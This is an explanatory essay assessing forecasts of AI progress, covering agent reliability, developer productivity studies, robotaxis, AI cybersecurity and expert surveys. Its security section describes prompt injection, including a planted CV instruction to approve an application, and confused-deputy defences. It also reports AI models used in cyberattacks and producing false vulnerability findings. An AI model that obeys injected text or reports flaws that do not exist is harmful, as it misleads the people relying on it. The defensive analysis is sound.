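By 2026 agents were doing much more real work, though often with help. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully at OpenAI. The rate of unaided success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code for running models.

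In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a real task their agents could complete 80 per cent of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents and 9 minutes for Google's. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly nine and six hours.

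The gap is real but probably smaller than that. Naam inferred the higher figures from the models' scores on a different index, so they are not METR's measurements. Some tasks that employees assign may be impossible or badly explained, which would lower even a perfect agent's success rate. The agents' success rate without help on two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled between March and October, although OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents.

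Judgment is a clearer weakness. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, although the best had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

Companies could deploy unreliable agents because people can often check work faster than they can do it. Suppose a job takes a programmer six hours, an agent succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the programmer lets the agent try first and does the job by hand when it fails, the job takes an average of 20 minutes plus 65 per cent of six hours, or 4 hours 14 minutes, which saves more than a quarter of the programmer's time. The saving disappears if checking takes about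 two hours, or if the programmer misses serious mistakes.

### Programmers misjudged their own tools

METR also tested whether programmers can tell how much AI helps them. In the first half of 2025, it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. The developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for that task.

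The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent. It increased the time by 19 per cent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. Economists and machine learning researchers whom METR consulted had expected an even larger saving, of almost 40 per cent.

These developers were skilled and were judging a familiar kind of work, but they lacked the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require for reliable intuition. A developer can see right away whether the code runs, but not how long the same task would have taken without the tool.

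METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time tasks took by 18 per cent for the original group and 4 per cent for the new one, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

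The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, but it is a good reason to distrust people's reports of their own productivity. The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's compute or 40 per cent of its staff to keep coding agents. That shows how much researchers value the tools, but not how much faster the tools make them.

### Cars and robots

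The roboticist Rodney Brooks has a better record than most forecasters of physical machines. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and once directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and spaceflight, with dates up to 2050 (Brooks, 2018), and has graded them every January since. He explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022) that he was responding to hype, including claims that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs.

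Company executives were much more optimistic. In 2016 Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020. Neither happened. In 2023 the authorities ordered some robotaxis off San Francisco's streets after the cars had blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. By the end of 2025, after 16 years of work, Google's sister company Waymo had opened driverless services to the public in only five US metropolitan areas.

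Brooks was too cautious about one important step. He predicted that, before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out, even within a limited area. Waymo was offering that to the public in San Francisco by 2024. Brooks doesn't count it as self-driving, because people sometimes help the cars remotely. A reader called bhelkey, replying to calvinfo's post of the *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, called this "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo's cars in California drove about 10,000 miles per human takeover in 2024. The reader's argument is stronger, because most people in 2018 would have called a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat driverless. Brooks still predicted how slowly such services would spread much more accurately than Zimmer or Musk did.

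His cautious forecasts were less accurate for software. In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner", as the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reported. Spending on AI has risen enormously since.

The compounding-error argument applies much better to cars than to programming, because a programmer can discard bad code and try again, but a car cannot undo a collision. A coding agent that fails half the time can still save work, while a car that needed rescuing every 10,000 miles would fail a typical American driver about once a year. Most of those failures would be harmless, but US drivers travel about 80 million miles per road death, so a company needs an enormous amount of driving to show that its cars are safer. Software agents that make payments or delete records are closer to cars,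 because their mistakes can be just as hard to reverse.

Physical machines also spread more slowly than software. A company can offer a new model to all its customers in a day, while a robotaxi operator has to buy cars, build depots and satisfy regulators in each city. Robots have less data to learn from, too. Language models trained on text that was already online, but nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel when they pick things up.

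Brooks therefore expects progress in robotics to stay slow. In 2018 he predicted that a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would not appear before 2048, and *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots* (Hiltzik, 2026) quotes him calling this "so much harder than most people imagine". His latest scorecard, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (2026), adds predictions for the years up to 2036. He expects the success of self-driving cars in the United States to depend on Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, and names the rate of human intervention as the main measure to watch. He also expects humanoid robots' hands to remain far clumsier than human hands throughout that period.

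## What did security experts foresee, and what did they miss?

Security engineers assume that somebody is trying to make a system fail, whereas calculations of how often an agent will fail usually cover only accidental mistakes. Assuming an attacker helped the engineers predict that AI systems would be hard to secure, but they were less successful at predicting how quickly AI would get good at breaking into other systems.

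### What security engineers assume

If a filter stops 99 per cent of attacks on an AI system, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attackers can do better, because they learn from failed attempts. Security engineers therefore judge a defence by how well it works against people who know about it and adapt to it.

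Security experts also put little trust in a designer's own tests. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in 1998 that anyone can create a cipher they themselves can't break. Designers test a defence against the attacks they thought of while building it, and other people will think of different ones.

Another rule is to keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted data. Many serious flaws in ordinary software arise when a program accepts text from a stranger and runs part of it as a command.

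### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The problem is older than deep learning. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game in which spammers rewrite their messages to get past whatever the filter has learned. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier name the wrong object in a photograph. The altered photograph often fooled other classifiers too.

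This surprised many machine learning researchers, because the same classifiers coped well with random noise. Simple arithmetic explains the difference. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. Suppose part of a network multiplies each value by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. If every value changes by one step in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 4. If someone chooses the directions so that the changes add up, it moves by about 1,500. Real networks are more complicated, but Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that they behave enough like this for the effect to occur.

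A security engineer would expect adversarial examples and prompt injection to remain a problem, since attackers can study each new defence. Researchers have published many defences against both, but these have repeatedly failed in independent tests. More than a decade after Szegedy's paper, nobody has found a general solution.

It was easier to predict that this weakness would persist than how much damage it would do, because the damage depends on how often criminals use it. Justin Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that few attackers need a change that nobody can see. For example, a vandal who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

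### Prompt injection and the SQL comparison

Language models have a similar weakness with text. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material an AI reads, and the AI treats it as an instruction. For example, if a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, an applicant might hide a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve the application.

Simon Willison, a web developer, named the attack "prompt injection" in September 2022, after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. But within days he wrote that he did not know how to solve the new problem.

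Databases take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a website looks up customers by inserting a visitor's text into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does, perhaps making it return every customer's record. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which their program sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before filling the gap, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command.

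In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in December 2025 that many security professionals expected something similar to work for AI. He said this expectation often led colleagues with web security experience to misunderstand prompt injection.

A language model has no separate place for untrusted text. It receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's text as a single sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can put markers around the untrusted part or train the model to prioritize their own instructions. Both make an attack less likely to work, but the markers are just more tokens for the model to interpret. Security experts were therefore right that failing to separate instructions from data was a weakness, but the fix for SQL injection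 did not carry over, because it depends on how a database reads a command.

David C prefers to compare a language model with a "confused deputy", a program that has privileges and can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. In the original example, from 1988, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file, and a user got the compiler to overwrite that file by naming it as the destination for some output. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks that language models are "inherently confusable" and that developers should therefore assume some attacks will succeed and limit the damage.

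One way to do this is to let ordinary code, rather than the model, decide which actions to allow. David C likes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then summarise it but not use the owner's access to send files or make payments. The rule would make assistants less useful, because people want them to read a message and act on it.

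David C claims there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. The evidence so far supports him, but he does not prove that such a fix is impossible, and somebody might design a model that handles instructions and data separately.

The comparison with SQL injection is more useful as a warning about how much harm to expect. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* used it that way when reporting an earlier NCSC warning. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. Better habits and safer default settings made the attack rare only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave if developers add language models to most applications without allowing for prompt injection. It is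 too early to score that forecast, which also depends on what developers do.

### Worthless bug reports

AI's own hacking ability includes two skills that forecasters have to distinguish. Vulnerability discovery is finding a flaw in software. Exploit development is working out how to use a known flaw to make the software do something its owner did not intend, such as run an attacker's commands.

OpenAI's March 2023 safety report on GPT-4 described tests by outside security experts. They found that the model could explain some flaws in short pieces of code, but was poor at building exploits and worse than existing tools at finding new flaws. This was a fair description, but it gave little idea of how long those weaknesses would last.

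Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, had to deal with the effects of such weaknesses. Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, and the project paid people who reported security flaws. In January 2024 Stenberg complained that some of them were sending reports written by AI. The reports looked detailed and plausible, so his team had to investigate them, but the flaws did not exist. In May 2025 he wrote that curl had still not received a valid security report made with AI's help. By July he estimated that about 20 per cent of the year's submissions were AI-generated junk, and that only about 5 per cent of all submissions described a real vulnerability.

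Suppose three people each spend an hour on every report. If one report in 20 is real, the team spends 60 hours for each real flaw it learns about, compared with six hours if half are real. Many bad reports can therefore make a project less secure, even if a few good ones come with them.

Stenberg's experience did not prove that AI was useless for finding flaws, because he saw only what people chose to send him, and rewards attracted people who sent chatbot output without checking it. In his January 2024 post, he had expected better AI tools to appear and suspected that even a small amount of human checking would greatly improve the results.

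He was right about both. In autumn 2025 a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent curl a long list of problems he had found with AI-based code analysers. The list led to about 50 fixes, mostly for ordinary bugs, and Stenberg praised the findings. But the careless reports kept coming, and in January 2026 Stenberg ended the cash rewards to remove the incentive for them.

Maintainers have been much happier with AI findings that come with evidence. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes how an engineer scanned software written in PHP, a language for building websites. The engineer focused on creating reproducers, which are small tests that trigger the suspected flaw, and let the maintainers judge how serious each flaw was. Nearly all the maintainers were supportive, and only one interaction was negative. When a report includes a reproducer, the sender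 has already done most of the checking that Stenberg's team had been doing for free.

### "Faster than most of us expected"

By the summer of 2025, AI was doing well at finding software flaws in settings where outsiders could check its results. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), an essay by Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier on the blog Schneier on Security, lists several examples. An AI system from the company XBOW reached the top of the US rankings on HackerOne, a site where people report flaws for rewards, after submitting more than 1,000 in a few months. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, seven teams' AI systems took four hours of computing to find 54 flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems also found 18 real flaws.

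Adkins, Evron and Schneier wrote that AI agents were improving at every phase of an attack "faster than most of us expected". All three had long careers in security, so their statement is useful evidence of what insiders had expected, but they did not give their earlier forecasts.

Criminals and governments were also starting to use these abilities. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations. Quartz described this and similar cases as the first real examples after years of warnings. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a few important decisions. Few of the attacks succeeded, and the model's output sometimes included false findings.

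Official language changed at about the same time. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large international panel of experts, treated AI's role in cyberattacks as mostly hypothetical in 2025 but described real incidents in 2026, as foxphilip points out in *5 Takes on Mythos*.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at hacking to release widely. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so they could fix their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

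Some people in the field thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several tests and had been released without causing a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated the two skills separately.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploit-development benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. It reached a level in April that the trend would have reached in about November. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

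The sceptics had reasons to think Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Some of the published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the tests were also too easy for both models to show a difference between them, but harder tests later showed one.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities published was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and organisations that spend far more on looking for flaws will find more of them even if their tools have not improved.

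Stenberg's project, curl, provided a partial check. Its code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and other AI tools had already examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four others that turned out not to be real. Stenberg saw "no evidence" that it was notably better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the earlier tools were already very good. Alternatively, curl may have had few flaws left to find, in which case the test is weak evidence of how Mythos Preview would do on less carefully maintained software.

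Mythos Preview had a clearer advantage in checking what it found. A model that can build a working exploit can confirm that a flaw is real, so people waste less time on false alarms. The maintainers of curl and the internet company Cloudflare both said that Mythos Preview produced few false alarms.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested longer attacks, using simulated networks in which an agent has to break into several machines in sequence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mythos Preview completed one simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it before. But Quinn reports that AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A real company may have staff who notice an intruder and shut off access halfway through.

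Restricting access to one model can protect people only for a while. Three months after the announcement, researchers told Axios that freely downloadable models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading companies' models. Criminals could also buy models with their safeguards removed, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

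PHP runs about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run commands on a web server. The flaws soon became known as PHP2Shell.

PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since an outside audit in 2024. They could not agree on a fix, because each option risked breaking existing software or creating new problems, and the few people with the necessary knowledge had other work. They also knew of no way for an attacker to use the flaw to run commands (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

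In August 2026 Calif, a security firm auditing PHP with AI tools, showed PHP's security team a working exploit. OpenAI and two other security companies found the same flaws. The developers were right in 2024 that nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, but that depended on how skilled attackers were at the time. Progress in exploit development therefore matters even if AI gets no better at finding flaws, because many projects have lists of old bugs that were judged harmless when nobody knew how to exploit them.

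The developers had planned to give the large hosting companies a fix before announcing the flaws. Rumours began to spread two days before the release, and Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit. Then Chainguard, a software distributor, released the fix more than six hours early. Volker Dusch, who worked on the response, said that anyone could now turn a fix into an exploit much faster than before (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*).

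Many people expected mass break-ins through the PHP2Shell flaws. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and Japanese banks did the same. Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks within a day, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Germany's federal security agency said the flaws were more complicated to exploit than expected (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

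Much of the early evidence was unreliable. Dusch found that several exploits circulating on social media worked only against specially modified copies of PHP. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then withdrew the claim (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*). Palo Alto Networks also withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

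By the afternoon of 26 October there were still no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Decoy servers run by one laboratory had received more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attempts on his own decoys, which he had set up to be easy to attack.

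Three days later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) described a campaign that the security company Dream had uncovered and attributed to a Chinese group. The attackers used a search engine to find about 19,000 internet-connected firewalls of one type. They narrowed these to 240 targets in four countries and broke into 24, including two that apparently belonged to a US government-affiliated organisation. Most of the attacks took place on 23 and 24 October, before the earlier reports that no break-ins were known.

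So a lack of reports in the first week was weak evidence that nobody had succeeded. Skilled attackers try not to be noticed, and on 22 of the 24 firewalls these attackers had only left themselves a way to return. Dream also found signs that they had used Claude Code and two Chinese AI models, though this does not show how much those tools contributed.

Even so, a targeted campaign against 24 firewalls is very different from the mass attack many people had feared. The security journalist Zack Whittaker admitted that he had expected a wave of hacks. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) gives three reasons why the wave did not come: the large hosts had the fix early, the flaws were hard to exploit, and the defenders were lucky.

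The first of these makes the forecast hard to score. The hosts installed the fix because experts had told them the danger was serious, so the warning probably helped prevent what it predicted. Nobody knows how many sites attackers would have broken into otherwise. On 3 December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the field had faced an emergency or overreacted.

The danger had not passed. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get the fix. The head of the security firm Trail of Bits said his company had a private exploit that worked on servers with normal settings. If attackers developed an equally reliable one, sites without the fix would be at much greater risk than they were in October.

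### How the NCSC's forecasts turned out

The NCSC published formal assessments of AI's effect on cyberattacks in January 2024 and May 2025. They use the fixed probability terms of British intelligence assessments, in which "almost certain" means at least about 95 per cent and "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent. About three in ten of the events that the agency calls unlikely should therefore still happen.

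| Year | The NCSC's judgment | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Attackers did adopt AI, but the forecast gave no figure for the increase |
| 2024 | Advanced uses of AI in attacks were unlikely before 2025 | The first well-documented large campaign came in autumn 2025 |
| 2025 | AI would almost certainly shorten the time between the announcement of a flaw and its use by attackers | Attackers used a tailored PHP exploit two days after the fix came out |
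| 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 | Mythos Preview completed whole attacks alone, but on simulated networks |

These forecasts have held up well, and the agency was right in 2025 to treat AI's help with finding and exploiting flaws as especially important. But they were also fairly safe, because both looked only two or three years ahead and predicted an increase without saying how large it would be. The PHP case is also only one example, and some attackers seem to have had a head start. Amazon saw attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix came out.

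The NCSC's forecast, in the last row, came closest to being wrong. When the NCSC made it, no public model could complete AISI's longer simulations, but Mythos Preview did so less than a year later. A forecaster who looked only at real attacks would have missed how quickly this ability was growing.

Security experts could give good advice without foreseeing that speed. In July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* discussed a joint statement on AI by the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). The statement's urgency was new, but Schneier observed that professionals had been recommending the measures in it for years, if not decades, and that many had come up at a congressional hearing in 1998.

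However, following the advice faster takes people, and free software projects have few contributors. According to Whittaker, the PHP Foundation says it receives more bug reports than before but has about the same number of contributors. Flaws were hard to find for much of computing's history, but as AI makes finding them easier, the main limit on security becomes repairing them. PHP's developers had already spent two years failing to agree on how to repair a flaw they knew about.

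## Do engineers forecast AI better than other people or simple trend lines?

Metcalfe's forecast failed and the NCSC's have held up, but individual cases like these can't show how well engineers in general predict AI. Measuring that requires many people to answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers. Researchers have made several such comparisons, some about technology in general and others about AI.

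### Extending the trend in costs

The simplest alternative to an expert forecast is a trend line. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested trend lines on historical cost data for 53 technologies. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a steady amount each year, plus a random shock. They then extended the trend from earlier years, using only the data available at the time, and compared the forecasts with actual costs.

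Suppose the yearly shocks have a typical size K, and a forecaster estimates the trend from m years of data. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error after t years is

K²(t + t²/m)

The t inside the brackets comes from new shocks, which accumulate every year. The t²/m comes from misjudging the trend, an error that grows the further the forecaster extends it. With five years of data, the typical error after ten years is five times as large as after one. Farmer and Lafond's full model also lets the shock in one year affect the next. After they adjusted for how erratic each technology was, the errors for all the technologies followed roughly the same distribution. A forecaster who uses a trend line can therefore estimate how wrong it is likely to be.

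A popular alternative is Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on Wright's law usually miss by about as much as a simple trend over time, and in the same direction.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested specialists against trend lines by comparing past forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from expert elicitation, in which researchers systematically ask specialists about future costs and how unsure they are. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the others came from four models based on either time or cumulative production. The models'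 central forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs more often. For 2030, the specialists generally gave narrower ranges than the models, so they were probably overconfident. But every method underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies.

Trend lines were less wrong than the specialists, even though the specialists were judging their own field. This counts against engineers' intuitions, but it doesn't show that trend lines forecast well in absolute terms.

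Two reviews of old predictions suggest that accuracy also depends on the subject. In a 2002 paper, Richard Albright assessed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Reviewers judged about 80 per cent of the predictions about computers and communications correct, but less than half of those in other fields. Albright attributed the difference to decades of steady trends in computing. In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti examined forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. These were fairly accurate overall, and significantly more accurate for information technology than for technology with mainly physical effects. Both reviews relied on people's judgment of whether a prediction had come true, which favours vague predictions more than a comparison with measured costs would.

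### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers have answered surveys about human-level AI for more than a decade, but the definitions have varied. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) describes the earliest survey covered here, in which human-level AI meant AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts, a research group, asked in its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

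| When researchers answered | Respondents | Year by which they gave a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The forecast date moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys, after the release of ChatGPT. Differences in wording are unlikely to explain the change, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical. Some researchers' forecasts had previously moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the combined date from people surveyed in both 2016 and 2019 went from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

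These dates are less reliable than they look. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a curve to each respondent's answers and then choose how to combine the curves (Adamczewski, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, 2024). Wording can matter even more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers gave 2047 for machines that could do every task, but 2116 when asked about automating every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about their field (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026).

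None of these dates has arrived, so nobody can score them yet. We need forecasts with nearer deadlines.

### Forecasting test scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict results on four AI benchmarks for June 2022. They predicted about 13 per cent on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, but the best model scored 50 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they predicted 57 per cent and the result was about 68 per cent. They were close on a test of recognising actions in video. They slightly overestimated how well image classifiers would resist adversarial examples, as scores on that benchmark barely moved.

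The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology. Others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about politics. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that have an answer so far. On AI, the two groups gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

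| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A good forecaster will sometimes give a low probability to what happens, but shouldn't do it four times out of four. Each time, the specialists gave the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the other forecasters did, which looks like evidence that expertise helps.

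Another possible explanation for the specialists' more accurate AI forecasts is that they were simply more optimistic. Climate specialists also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. They also predicted that machines would remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in a year, while superforecasters predicted 320,000. The total was about 10,000.

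Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But the typical individual in either group failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the trend. The choice of questions somewhat favored the rules, since many concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

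### A panel of experts misses a mathematical breakthrough

Since June 2025 FRI has surveyed a panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the second survey, answered in August and September 2025, FRI asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040 (FRI, *Wave 2*, 2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

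In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, in a language that computers can check. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed every step by the next day.

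The experts' near-term forecasts look close to the base rate. People had solved one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution would be about 9 per cent by the end of 2027 and 19 per cent by the end of 2030. Many of the panellists who gave low probabilities cited this record. They also thought that such problems needed new concepts, which language models could not produce without a different design. One mathematician pointed out that gifted teenagers solve olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career.

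Procedure partly explains some of the low numbers. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and several panellists thought this ruled out 2027 whatever AI could do. But the other forecasts were no better. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' public page *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035, though that question was harder to satisfy because the AI had to work alone and a journal had to publish the result. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open problem of this kind was about 2054, which was 28 years too late.

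Todd, a writer on AI who joined FRI's panel, grades his own forecasts just as strictly. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

### People who expected fast progress did better

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. It recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Nearly three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, mostly for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

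| What they predicted | Level when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software issues | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

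These mostly junior people forecast benchmark results well, and better than the professors and superforecasters had in 2022. The comparison isn't quite fair, since this group was forecasting one year ahead instead of several. Within the group, those who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

The survey's median forecaster also gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high" during the year, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give a non-expert meaningful help. Epoch AI notes that biology experts in a separate study also drastically underestimated how much a model could help non-experts. This is probably the closest parallel to engineers forecasting AI, because the biologists knew the task well but misjudged what the model could do.

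### Forecasts that were too fast

Bold forecasts sometimes overestimate the pace of AI progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had reached about 65 per cent of the pace they had described. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified reached 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than in the scenario.

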